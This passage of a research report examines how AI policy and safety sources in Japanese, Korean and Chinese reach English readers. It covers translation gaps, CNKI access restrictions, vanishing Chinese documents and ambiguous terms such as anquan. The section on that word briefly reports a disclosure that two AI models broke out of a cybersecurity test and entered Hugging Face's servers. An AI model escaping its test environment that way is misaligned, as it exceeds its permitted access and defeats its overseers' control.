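Databases could collect the records in bulk. COAR's *KCI (Korea Citation Index) Open Access Repository*, an entry in an international directory of repositories, gives a working address where software can copy KCI's metadata. The National Research Foundation's *KCI Citation Information Service* provides citation data to anyone with a key from the government's data portal. CSET's merged corpus has no Japanese or Korean database among its sources.

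### English versions from Japan's safety institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government body, translates many of its documents into English. In July 2026, its list of publications had 29 entries, 15 of them with an English title. At least three of the other 14 also have a full or partial English version, so the titles alone understate how much is available in English.

| Document | Released in Japanese | English version |
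|---|---|---|
| General guide to evaluating AI safety, version 1.10 | 28 March 2025 | Yes, with the same date |
| Report on AI's effects on society | 31 October 2025 | Main text with the same date, but no interview minutes |
| Guide to evaluating AI safety in healthcare | 2 April 2026 | Guide and summary |
| Task-force report on evaluation tools | 15 April 2026 | Summary |
| Annual report for 2025 | 28 April 2026 | Yes |
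| General guide to evaluating AI safety, version 1.20 | 7 July 2026 | None on the guide's page in August 2026 |

A cover date does not show when a document went online, so translation may take longer than these dates suggest. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) is dated 31 March 2026, four weeks before the institute released it. An English file could have appeared weeks after the Japanese one and still carry the original date, as Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) does. Both English editions refer readers to the original text for accuracy.

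The English version of the same guide lagged behind the Japanese. Japan AISI released version 1.20 because AI agents had become common, and added new points to check and new examples. In August 2026 the page for Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024) described this update in English but offered the new version only in Japanese. The only English file was version 1.00, from September 2024, so a foreign developer who downloaded it would have missed the additions on agents.

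In other cases the English version appears promptly but is shorter. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関する具体的な影響の調査報告書* (2025) examines how generative AI affects society. The contractor, NRI SecureTechnologies, collected about 50 sources, mostly news reports, chose 20 for closer study and grouped them into 12 topics. It then interviewed two organisations on each of five topics. The minutes of the ten interviews take up 42 of the report's 107 pages.

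Japan AISI's *Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025), the English edition, summarises the interviews and refers readers to an appendix "in Japanese" for the minutes. The minutes contain the sort of operational detail that risk assessors find hard to get:

- A fact-checking organisation published about 10 checks a month in 2022 and 40 in 2025. It attributed the rise to its own greater capacity, not to more false information. It also found AI detection tools less reliable than people, and had no use for a result such as "65% deepfake".
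- A financial company was preparing an AI avatar to answer customers' questions. Wrong answers were below 3%, but staff had to monitor the logs every day so that the company could contact anyone the avatar had misled.
- A group that patrols the internet for sexual images made with AI had listed about 50 services that produce them in November 2024. Most had since become inaccessible, but new ones with a different appearance had replaced them.

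An analyst who measured AI-made misinformation in Japan by counting fact-checks would badly overestimate its growth. Still, ten organisations are a small sample, and Japan AISI presents their answers as each organisation's own views.

The healthcare guide has a smaller gap of the same kind. Japan AISI's Japanese announcement of the guide, *ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイドの公開*, mentions some parts of the guide in a format that AI services can read directly, and a collection of prompts and agent skills for carrying out the evaluation. The English announcement mentions neither, so a foreign hospital or developer might never learn about the parts that are easiest to use.

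### A Japanese testing tool and benchmark

In September 2025 Japan AISI released software for testing AI systems against its guides, and announced it in English as well as Japanese. The release included a dataset, according to the institute's summary of its year, *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. The software and dataset are open source, so foreign testers can use them.

The discussion of the tool's shortcomings is less accessible to English readers. Japan AISI set up a task force that included NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft to identify problems with the testing software and consider new functions. The full report (Japan AISI, 2026) is in Japanese, and the English version (Japan AISI, 2026) is a summary.

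The full report defines AI safety broadly, including fairness, privacy, security and transparency. A count of Japanese documents on "AI safety" would therefore include many that Concordia AI's narrow definition would exclude.

Japan AISI is also involved in JAI-Trust, a project to build a benchmark for the safety and security of Japanese generative AI. Murakami Akiko, the institute's director, presented the institute's work to the project in May 2026 (村上 (2026), in *AISIの活動紹介*). A benchmark written in Japanese can test for problems that one translated from English might miss, such as insults or scams that depend on Japanese customs.

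### What South Korea's safety institute publishes

Much of the Korea AI Safety Institute's translation work is from English into Korean. On 4 March 2026 the institute announced an official Korean version of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. The 2026 edition was already out in English, and the institute planned to translate it later. In July 2026 it announced a Korean guide to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a year after the code came out (*EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*, 2026).

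The Korean version of the safety report contains material that the English original lacks. Members of a Korean consortium on AI safety supplied examples of domestic laws, institutions and technical developments, and the institute added some of them. Foreign analysts have little reason to open a translation of a report they can read in English, so they could easily miss these additions.

Korea AISI also publishes original work in English. For one issue of the *AI Safety Forecast Report*, Jang, Choi and colleagues mapped 849 links between 232 keywords in 125 news articles from August to October 2025. Terms such as "risk", "regulation", "China" and "Anthropic" were at the centre of the network.

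The fifth issue, which covers news from May to July 2026, ranks keywords by three measures of how central they are. Korea AISI's *다섯 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026) reports that "AI safety institute" came first and "Anthropic" second on all three. "Risk", "United States", "regulation" and "governance" had led the four earlier issues. Korea AISI interprets the change as a shift of attention towards the organisations that do safety work, but warns that the ranking reflects its own interests and the news it monitors. That news probably includes a lot of coverage of safety institutes.

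The Japanese and Korean institutes also test AI agents jointly with counterparts in other countries, and publish those results in English.

### Japan's law and guidelines

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets out principles and provides for no fines, so it has few binding details for English readers to miss. Most of the practical content is in plans and voluntary guidelines. The Cabinet adopted an AI Basic Plan under the Act in December 2025. Slides by the Japan Digital Health Alliance (2026) identify "trustworthy AI" as the plan's central idea and describe combining innovation with safety as the Japanese AI industry's way to win.

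The *AI Guidelines for Business* matter more to companies. Two ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The next month, the *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) from Kitahama Partners, a Japanese law firm, reported it in Japanese and English, with a provisional English translation of the official release. That translation covers the announcement but not the guidelines themselves. TIMEWELL, which published an English column on the changes, described the primary sources as available only in Japanese.

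TIMEWELL also warned that some of the changes only clarify what words mean. Companies that mistake them for new requirements may waste legal and engineering time. Readers need to compare the old and new wording to tell the difference, which is hard to do from a summary.

### South Korea's Basic Act and its decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act has more binding detail and took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's full English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, is publicly available. But the Act leaves important matters to later rules. For example, it lists fields in which AI counts as "high-impact", such as the assessment of school pupils, but allows a presidential decree to add others.

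*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, found "scant detail" in the Act on how far its duties extend and which companies they apply to. Companies have to look for that detail in the decree and the ministry's guidelines.

The government gave foreigners some warning. On 12 November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) issued an English press release announcing a draft decree, two draft notifications and five draft guidelines. The drafts were on the website of a Korean government agency. On 24 December the regulatory news service MLex reported that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The ministry had refused to suspend the Act's obligations but promised to suspend fines temporarily.

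English accounts of the final decree are harder to reconcile. MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) reported on 21 January that the decree and other rules would take effect with the Act the next day. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the decree that the president signed that day omits provisions announced during drafting. Both accounts could be right. A decree can follow its draft closely and still omit something, or the ministry may have moved the missing provisions into other rules. Reading the Korean text of Presidential Decree No. 36053 would resolve the discrepancy.

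Some English guidance was also out of date. Five days after the Act took effect, the American law firm Cooley wrote in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) that the ministry was responsible for finalising the decrees. A client could have concluded that the technical details were still to come. But according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, the decree took effect in January and the government published its key guidelines the same month.

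Companies can now get general advice in English on South Korea's AI law. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a page from the US government's export agency, advises firms to check whether they comply before launching a product there. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim tells clients about a government help desk for questions on the Act. These summaries help a firm decide whether the law might apply, but it still needs someone who can read the Korean to find out exactly what it must do.

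Even English material on the Act takes some care to find, because the Act has no single English name. CSET calls it a "framework act", following the guidelines of a Korean legal research institute, but notes that another translation of the Korean term would be more literal. MLex ends the title with "the Creation of a Foundation for Trust", Digital Policy Alert with "Creation of a Trust Base", and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* with "the Establishment of Foundation for Trustworthiness". A search for one exact title would miss documents that use the others.

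South Korea's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, also in Korean, was published in February 2026 and covers 12 areas of strategy, including regulatory reform, computing infrastructure and defence. A foreign analyst who followed only the Basic Act, which sets rules for companies, would miss much of what the government itself plans to do with AI.

### Russian, French, German, Spanish and Arabic

No one appears to have counted the AI safety papers in any of these five languages or measured how many of them an English search misses. Each language has at least one obvious place to start looking.

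| Language | Source | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | eLIBRARY.RU | Russian journals and the national citation index |
| French | HAL | France's national open archive, which accepts papers in French |
| German | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Official guidance on AI security, some of it also in English |
| Spanish | SciELO | Free journals, mainly from Latin America |
| Arabic | Arabic Citation Index | Arabic journals, searchable on the Web of Science platform |

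The gap probably differs a great deal among these languages. The European Union publishes its AI Act in all its official languages, and the English text has the same legal force as the others. English readers can therefore read the Union's own rules in full, though they may miss national guidance on how to apply them. Russia, the Arab states and Spanish-speaking Latin America have no such arrangement, so English readers depend on whatever translations governments, law firms or researchers make.

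The research literature is harder to judge. HAL has become more important for French-language papers since arXiv began to require a full English version of every paper. The number of Russian articles that OpenAlex mislabelled as English suggests that a large literature is easy to overlook, but that estimate covers all subjects, not just AI.

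## Sources that close, move or disappear

An analyst who has found a foreign source and can read it may still lose it. Suppliers cut off customers, websites move their files and officials delete pages. The best evidence comes from China, where CNKI partly closed to foreigners in 2023 and researchers have measured how often official websites fail to load and how many policy documents disappear.

### CNKI closes and reopens

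Chinese regulators were investigating CNKI before it closed anything to foreigners. The market regulator began an antitrust investigation in May 2022, and on 24 June the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review. The CAC believed that CNKI held a large amount of personal information and sensitive information on scientific achievements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Investigation into CNKI*. Library Learning Space (2022) reported that the CAC also mentioned national defence and core technologies.

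CNKI's *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* (2023), dated 17 March, gave customers two weeks' warning and no date for resumption. From 1 April, foreign libraries lost access to theses, conference papers, patents and statistics. Four librarians' groups objected in the Council on East Asian Libraries' *Joint statement* (2023) that CNKI had cut off material libraries had already paid for. They also asked CNKI to stop deleting the index records of removed items, because the records at least let researchers know that the documents exist.

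Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* pointed out that CNKI's journal database, its largest, stayed open. Some journal articles disappeared, but for copyright reasons. Analysts of Chinese AI could therefore still read most journal articles, but not the theses, which make up a large part of the Chinese-language literature.

The terms varied even within Hong Kong. HKBU Library's *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023) said theses would stay available. Lingnan University lost access to theses but had regained it by 10 July, according to Lingnan University Library (2023).

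The CAC fined CNKI's operators 50 million yuan (about $7 million) in September 2023. Xinhua's *Chinese academic database fined for privacy violations* (2023) gives two reasons for the fine, neither related to foreign readers: 14 CNKI apps had collected personal information without consent, and the operators had kept it after users closed their accounts.

Most of the suspended material returned in stages the next spring, as two editions of East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024) show.

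| Material | April 2023 | March 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theses in the humanities, education and economics | Suspended | Open for testing | Open |
| Theses in science, engineering, medicine, politics, military affairs and law | Suspended | Closed, including abstracts | Open |
| Conference papers | Suspended | Open | Open |
| Statistical yearbooks | Suspended | Open | Open |
| Patents | Suspended | Closed | Closed |

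CNKI groups theses on electronics and information science together, and most AI theses probably belong in that group. The group was among the last to return, along with theses on military affairs. But theses on chemistry and agriculture were also among the last, so the order is not evidence that officials were worried about AI in particular. East View does not appear to have published a later edition, so it is unclear whether the patents have come back.

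### Reading papers and collecting data

Readers abroad can now use much of CNKI again. In April 2026 the Hong Kong Polytechnic University Library's page *中國知網 CNKI (AI-Powered)* offered journals, theses, newspapers and yearbooks. East View still sells the journals database, which has more than 60 million articles.

A reader's access also depends on what their library bought. The University of California has four of CNKI's ten thesis series, covering the humanities, politics and law, education, and economics, but none of the science and technology series, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). The University of Victoria in Canada subscribes to only two of CNKI's journal series, neither of which covers computing, according to University of Victoria Libraries' *CAJ Chinese Journals Fulltext Database (CNKI)*. These libraries evidently bought for scholars of Chinese society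 and culture. Someone studying Chinese AI at either university would miss much of the technical literature even with CNKI fully open.

To count papers, an analyst needs the title, authors, institution and date of every relevant one, in a form that software can process. Ordinary library licences let people read papers but seldom let them collect this data. Kyoto University's *Conditions of Use and Licensing Restrictions for E-Resource* warns that licences generally forbid systematic downloading by program and that the whole university may lose access after a violation. Text mining may need separate permission from the publisher. In China, Zhejiang University similarly tells CNKI users not to download full texts in bulk, even with the reference manager EndNote.

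CNKI also withholds records from some companies that help readers find its papers. Ex Libris' *CNKI*, a notice from a supplier of library software, says that CNKI is not currently providing metadata. Ex Libris marks its old CNKI collections "Not Maintained" and removes those with broken links. A library's catalogue may therefore omit papers that its readers have access to.

The 2024 reopening thus restored access for reading but not necessarily access to data, and CSET's merged corpus still lacks its former Chinese sources. An analyst with a library card can search CNKI for a term and read a few hundred results closely. That is enough to learn what engineers are working on, but it is a poor basis for measuring how China's share of AI research has changed.

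### Why CNKI closed

CNKI officially attributed the suspension to China's rules on sending data abroad, which took effect on 1 September 2022. The company said it had to complete a compliance procedure before it could resume the services.

In May 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported another reason. According to Bloomberg's summary, people with knowledge of the matter said that American think-tank reports based on public Chinese data had alarmed senior officials. CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had written some of these reports. According to Schneider and Zhang (2023), the alarming subjects included cooperation between the military and private companies, the PLA's computer chip purchases, and a programme for recruiting scientists from abroad. Fox News named CSET's *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 report that used thousands of public purchasing records to show how the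 PLA obtained American-designed chips.

CSET replied that it had received notice of the CNKI changes in March, as had many other organisations and university libraries. It called the disruption "dismaying" but said it would continue its work. CSET researchers later wrote in *Time* to defend their use of Chinese data as accurate, balanced and responsible. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argued that less information made both countries less safe.

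Both explanations could be true, since a broad data law gives officials a legal way to close sources that worry them for other reasons. But the think-tank reports are a weaker explanation for the CNKI suspension than for restrictions on other sources. The antitrust case began before *Silicon Twist* came out, and the cybersecurity review began the month it was published. *Silicon Twist* also relied on purchasing records, not theses. And if officials had wanted to hide military research, they would have had little reason to let foreigners read theses on military affairs again a year later.

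The *Journal*'s account fits procurement records better, because those records were the evidence in the report that reportedly caused the most concern. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government does not appear to have confirmed it.

### Company and financial databases

Analysts use company databases to find out who owns an AI firm or which companies supply the military. Several of these databases restricted foreign access at about the same time as CNKI. China Observers' *When the Evidence Base on China Becomes a Policy Risk* describes how Wind, a leading financial data provider, cut offshore access to information on companies' shareholders and who ultimately controls them. Qichacha and Tianyancha, which compile company registrations, at times stopped serving offshore users.

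These suppliers could cut off foreign users without blocking foreign internet addresses. Some cancelled licences. Qichacha required a Chinese phone number, according to MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, and these are hard for foreigners to get because each number is linked to an identity card.

Qichacha later passed a government assessment for exporting data and planned an overseas version. That version could omit details in the domestic one, and its users might not be able to tell. Another company database, Aiqicha, was still blocking visitors from outside mainland China in November 2025, citing "relevant laws and regulations".

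### Why official websites do not load

When a Chinese government page fails to load, foreigners often assume that someone has blocked it. Most failures in Brussee's test of all 13,508 official websites had another cause. Brussee tried each site three times from each location, waited 15 seconds per attempt, and used the results from Shanghai to identify sites that were simply broken. These were the results from outside mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan:

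| Result | Share of sites | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded | 47–50% | |
| Timed out | 38–40% | Mostly network bottlenecks |
| Server refused the request | 5–7% | Deliberate blocking |
| Foreign address system could not find the site | 2–3% | Deliberate blocking |
| Other errors | About 5% | Mostly broken sites or sites that reject automated visits |

Testing from the United States, Brussee found that 1,125 sites, or 8.3%, were clearly blocking visitors. Some of the sites that timed out may also block foreigners, but those requests didn't get far enough to show it. Brussee assumed that 5.6% of them do, the rate of server refusals among all sites, which raises the total to about 1,420, or 10.5%. Using the refusal rate among only the servers that the requests reached, nearly 10%, would raise the total to about 12%. On any of these figures, deliberate blocking explains less than a quarter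 of the failures.

The evidence for network bottlenecks is good but indirect. Brussee traced one request from the Netherlands to a government department in Shaanxi province. It reached China in about a quarter of a second, then bounced between several Chinese cities and never reached the department. Time-outs were most common far from the main internet gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They were not especially common in Xinjiang or Tibet, where a government trying to hide information would have the most reason to cause them.

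Policy may still contribute indirectly to slow access from abroad. Inspectors check whether government sites load quickly in China but do not test them from abroad, so local officials have little reason to improve foreign connections. MERICS describes the small number of international internet gateways as a political choice that makes traffic easier to control.

Deliberate blocking is patchy and changes often. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has blocked them from its Chinese-language site since September 2023. The national legislature blocked them for only three days, in May 2024. Jiangxi blocked them from all its provincial-level sites in early 2025 but had stopped by November. About a third of the sites that block the rest of the world still admit visitors from Hong Kong and Taiwan. A blocked page may therefore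 open later or from another place.

The overall failure rate also exaggerates the problem for analysts who mainly follow national policy, because local sites failed more often than national ones. In an earlier test of 517 of the most visited government sites, MERICS could open 74% of links from its test locations.

### Documents that vanish or never appear

*Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy* (Brussee, 2024) reports an October 2023 check of more than 4,000 links to policy documents collected in 2021. Of these links, 80.2% still worked, and 10% led to websites that would not load. Website redesigns had broken 7.7%, and officials had apparently removed 1.9% individually.

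Deliberate removal therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the dead links. Careless redesigns can do more damage. When the housing ministry rebuilt its website, it did not carry over a large archive of local policy documents, including early plans for the social credit system.

Many more documents are never published, so a link checker cannot detect that they are missing. Chinese policy documents carry serial numbers, so if numbers 5 and 7 are public and 6 is not, someone has probably withheld number 6. Brussee used these gaps, and an estimate of how many documents followed the last known number, to estimate what share of its documents the State Council, China's cabinet, publishes. The public share of its most authoritative series fell from 88% in 2018 to 54.5% in 2022.

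### Missing not at random

How much harm a gap does depends on why the documents are missing. Let R be 1 if a document is available and 0 if it is not. Let X be what an analyst knows about every document, such as its date and the ministry that issued it, and let Y be what the document contains. The gaps are missing not at random if

P(R = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(R = 1 | X)

A document's content affects its chance of being available, even among documents with the same date and issuer. If only the issuer mattered, an analyst could correct for the missing documents by giving more weight to the surviving ones from secretive ministries. No such correction works when availability depends on the missing text itself, which nobody can see.

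The following numbers are invented. A government issues 1,000 documents on AI, of which 800 concern consumer services and 200 concern military uses.

| | Issued | Available after random loss | Available after selective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer services | 800 | 624 | 720 |
| Military uses | 200 | 156 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 780 |
| Military share | 20% | 20% | 8% |

In both cases 22% of the documents are missing, so the overall loss rate does not reveal the bias. After selective loss, an analyst would conclude that the government cared much less about military AI than it actually did. Similarly, if officials began withholding most military documents halfway through the period, interest in the subject would seem to collapse even if they were writing as many as before.

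The analyst could recover the true figure by dividing the 60 surviving documents by their 30% survival rate, but only if they knew that rate. *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) argues that restrictions on Chinese sources increasingly produce such gaps.

### Which AI topics are most at risk

Chinese officials often cite policies by title, including some that the government has never released. In the 2024 study, Brussee collected these titles and compared them with those of public documents. Documents about citizens' daily lives, such as those on education and the environment, were more likely to be public than documents about security, the Communist Party, or science and technology. The government had not released its 2021–2025 five-year plan for science, technology and innovation, although local documents confirmed that it existed.

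National plans for AI research are therefore probably at high risk, but Brussee reported on science and technology as a whole, not on AI separately. The data on publication rates end in 2022.

The evidence is more direct for military AI. The PLA tenders that CSET collected from 2023 and 2024 are no longer online at their source, and the *Journal* reported earlier restrictions on procurement documents. Nobody has measured how many other tenders have disappeared or whether AI tenders disappear more often than the rest.

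Rules for AI companies and consumer services are probably the least likely to disappear, because people cannot comply with rules they have not seen. Brussee found that regulations were among the documents most likely to be public. Internal documents, such as reports, requests for approval and evaluations, were more often missing.

There appears to be no evidence that Chinese authorities are removing research on AI safety. Much of the work on frontier models is in English and on foreign servers, where Chinese officials could not easily delete it. Applied safety research in Chinese journals and theses is easier to lose access to, since foreign readers depend on the CNKI database for most of it.

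Political sensitivity doesn't reliably predict which sources will disappear. Feng and Douglas (2025), in *How Bad Is China's Economy?*, reported that Chinese officials had stopped publishing hundreds of economic and social data series, including reports on soy sauce production.

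## How foreign-language sources reach English readers

Even when a foreign document is publicly available online, someone has to notice it before it can be translated. A small group of university projects, think tanks, newsletters and individual translators appears to do most of the public work of finding and translating Chinese AI sources.

### Who translates

The US government once made many more of its translations of foreign media public. From the 1940s, its Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) translated foreign broadcasts and newspapers, and libraries could buy much of the output. The CIA's Open Source Center replaced FBIS in 2005. The service that sold the translations to the public ended in 2013, so FBIS's successors now work mainly for officials. Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, mention two calls for a revival. Dennis Wilder, a former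 CIA official, wanted FBIS back, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposed a separate agency for open-source intelligence.

Some of the government's expertise has moved to CSET, which has its own translation team. Its manager, Ben Murphy, spent 14 years at the CIA in jobs including linguist and translation manager, according to his CSET staff page. The team also shares its vocabulary through Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which is free to download. Dewey Murdick of CSET put its size at more than 15,000 terms.

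ETO's *Introducing Scout* credits four channels with bringing Chinese views on technology into English: ChinAI, ChinaTalk, DigiChina and CSET's translators. ETO has added Scout, a search tool for Chinese articles. CSIS, a Washington think tank, runs a translation archive called Interpret: China. Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* introduces what may be the newest specialist newsletter. Bill Bishop's newsletter Sinocism and David Cowhig's translation blog cover Chinese politics in general but often discuss AI.

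| Project | Run and funded by | Output | How it chooses texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET translations | Georgetown University; in-house team | Full translations and short guides to them | Staff decide |
| Scout | CSET's ETO | Summaries, e-mail alerts and editors' picks | News and commentary from selected Chinese outlets |
| ChinAI | Jeffrey Ding, with paid contributors; readers' tips | More than 360 issues, "sometimes weekly" | Readers vote on a list of articles |
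| ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider and colleagues; readers' subscriptions | Newsletter and podcast | Editors decide |
| DigiChina | Stanford University | Expert forums on major documents | Editors invite specialists |
| Interpret: China | CSIS; Carnegie Corporation of New York | At least 335 translations | Published criteria |
| China AI Bulletin | Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit | Fortnightly briefing | Five fixed subject areas |
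| AI Safety in China | Concordia AI, Beijing | Newsletter with summaries | Editors decide |

No one seems to have added up the staff or budgets of these projects. The people behind them also overlap. Bishop and Manoj Kewalramani, who writes a newsletter on the *People's Daily*, both sit on the advisory board of Interpret: China. So when several projects pick the same text, their choices may reflect shared habits more than independent judgements that the text matters.

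Nearly all of this effort goes to Chinese-language sources. CSET has also translated Russian AI policies and South Korea's Basic Act, but readers who need Japanese or Korean documents depend mostly on official translations and law firms.

### Which texts they choose

CSIS's criteria favour prominent texts. Its staff and outside experts consider the author's and publisher's affiliations and reputation, how widely others cite the document, and whether it states the official line or makes a new argument that could influence policy. They also consider whether it is meant to signal a position to readers at home or abroad. A study of how to test AI agents might do well on affiliation if a state committee wrote it, but it would do badly on most of the other criteria.

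The best evidence on the results comes from *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, which compared 335 Chinese texts in the archive with their English versions. It found that the archive's slant came less from mistranslation than from which texts were chosen and how they were presented. The selected texts repeatedly presented China in terms of security competition and economic development, with periods of heavier attention to Taiwan and military tension. When the English sounded aggrieved or urgent, the Chinese often did too.

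That study covers all subjects, not just AI, and examined only texts that CSIS had translated, so it cannot show how the archive differs from the texts CSIS did not translate. No one appears to have compared the AI documents translated into English with all those published in Chinese. The claim that translators prefer official, alarming or fashionable texts is an inference from their selection criteria and from individual cases.

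English coverage of Chinese sources can follow within days or take months. On Monday 14 September 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported on an essay that China's minister of state security had published over the weekend. The minister named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. Cowhig had posted an item on state security and AI the day before. By contrast, ChinAI covered CAICT's long safety report of November 2025 sixteen weeks after its release.

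Texts about China's weaknesses can take years to reach English readers. In 2018 the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 imported technologies that China depended on. According to CSET, its May 2022 report *Chokepoints* made the articles available in English for the first time.

An author's rank also affects how much of a text reaches English readers. One 2026 issue of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, opened with a speech by Xi Jinping, which Sinocism translated in full. Manoj's *Deep dive into Qiushi's latest edition* summarised other articles from the issue, including one by Sun Maosong on how large language models affect knowledge production and a rather critical one by Zhang Jun on basic research. A reader who wants to know what Chinese scientists think is going wrong might learn more from Zhang than from Xi. Five-year plans get the same close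 attention as leaders' speeches, as in DigiChina's forum on the latest one.

Individual translators choose material that interests them. Cowhig's *Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (2026) offers "intriguing Chinese articles on AI I've run across recently". Related posts listed in Cowhig's *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy* (2026) cover state security, the fight against corruption, and young scholars' views on art and relationships. Cowhig calls talk of an AI doomsday a distraction and is not drawn to these articles by alarm.

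If translators prefer certain kinds of documents, English readers can get a distorted view of what is published. As an invented example, suppose Chinese institutions publish 1,000 documents on AI, of which 40 warn of catastrophe and 960 are routine. If translators choose a quarter of the warnings and 1% of the rest, English readers get 10 warnings and about 10 routine documents. Warnings would make up half of what they read but only 4% of what was published. The same would happen with military texts or any other kind that translators prefer.

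Evidence suggests that sources are not chosen simply for drama. ChinAI's readers voted for CAICT's dry announcement of its 2026 safety tests. The China AI Bulletin monitors standards and government filings as well as speeches. ETO's (2023) highlights from Scout included SciGuard, a tool for preventing the misuse of scientific AI models, alongside hypersonics and nuclear reactors.

Routine work reaches English readers, but often as a paragraph in a newsletter. According to CSET's *ETO Scout* (2023), Scout collects news and commentary, which leaves out most journal papers and standards. ETO published the 26th set of editors' picks in January 2026, a little over two years after the fourth, so the picks appear slightly less than once a month.

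Chinese state media also influence what reaches English readers, and like foreign translators, they evidently find warnings worth passing on. On 12 February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published parts of an interview in English between the AI researcher Zeng Yi and a *People's Daily* commentator. The headline continued "Better slow than sorry". Zeng says something similar in the Chinese text from 人民日报 (2026), the *People's Daily*, where he argues for slowing down slightly and building a firm foundation for safety rather than rushing into a disaster. But an earlier conversation between the two, from 9 January, ran under the more neutral headline *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence").

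### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. English-speaking AI researchers usually use "safety" for preventing harm from a system that malfunctions or pursues the wrong goal, and "security" for protecting against attackers. A translator has to choose one word or write "safety/security" every time, as Ding does.

*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a short article on *Qiushi*'s website, uses the word *anquan* 18 times, in at least four senses. It discusses OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

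| Phrase in the article | Natural English | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 安全漏洞 | Security hole | A flaw that an attacker can exploit |
| 实现人工智能安全 | Achieve AI safety | Keeping AI from harming people |
| 国家安全 | National security | The interests of the state |
| 内生安全能力 | Built-in safety, or built-in security | Unclear |

The phrase 内生安全 comes from a passage about limiting what AI agents may decide and do, which suggests that 安全 means "safety" here. But Chinese cybersecurity engineers use the same phrase for defences built into the design of a network, so it could also mean "security".

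The choice between "safety" and "security" affects what people find and what they conclude. A search for "AI safety" misses a report whose translator wrote "AI security". Always choosing "security" makes Chinese officials seem to care only about hackers and political stability, while always choosing "safety" makes them seem to share the concerns of Western alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Ding's "safety/security" avoids a false choice but can be vaguer than the original. For example, ChinAI's list of CAICT's test categories includes "AI-empowered safety/security capabilities", with a test of agents that automate such work. "Security" alone would probably have been clearer.

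"Safety" and "security" are easier to tell apart in Japanese and Korean. Japan AISI uses the English loanword セーフティ for "safety", and Japanese has another loanword for computer security. Korean uses 안전 for safety and 보안 for security.

Other common terms in Chinese AI policy are just as ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS explains that "controllability" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, uses it in the last sense when calling for a path of AI development that China controls itself. Zhong quotes Xi using the same term to mean that AI should be safe and under control, and "controllable" is a correct translation of both uses.

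Specialists who agree on a translation may still disagree about its significance. Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati thinks "inherent" may show concern about flaws in the design of models, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that Xi placed the phrase prominently and saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Someone reading only the English text would probably overlook the wording that both analysts point to.

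### "Explosion" or "burst"

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during a 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) and threaten human survival. In the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) translates the phrase as "intelligence explosion" but notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst".

In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term for an AI improving itself, with each improvement making the next one faster. The usual Chinese translation is 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), whose last two characters mean "explosion". Yang's essay describes the rise of deep learning with a different word, *baofa*, which is used for volcanic eruptions, disease outbreaks and sudden surges. In the essay, it means only that the field took off.

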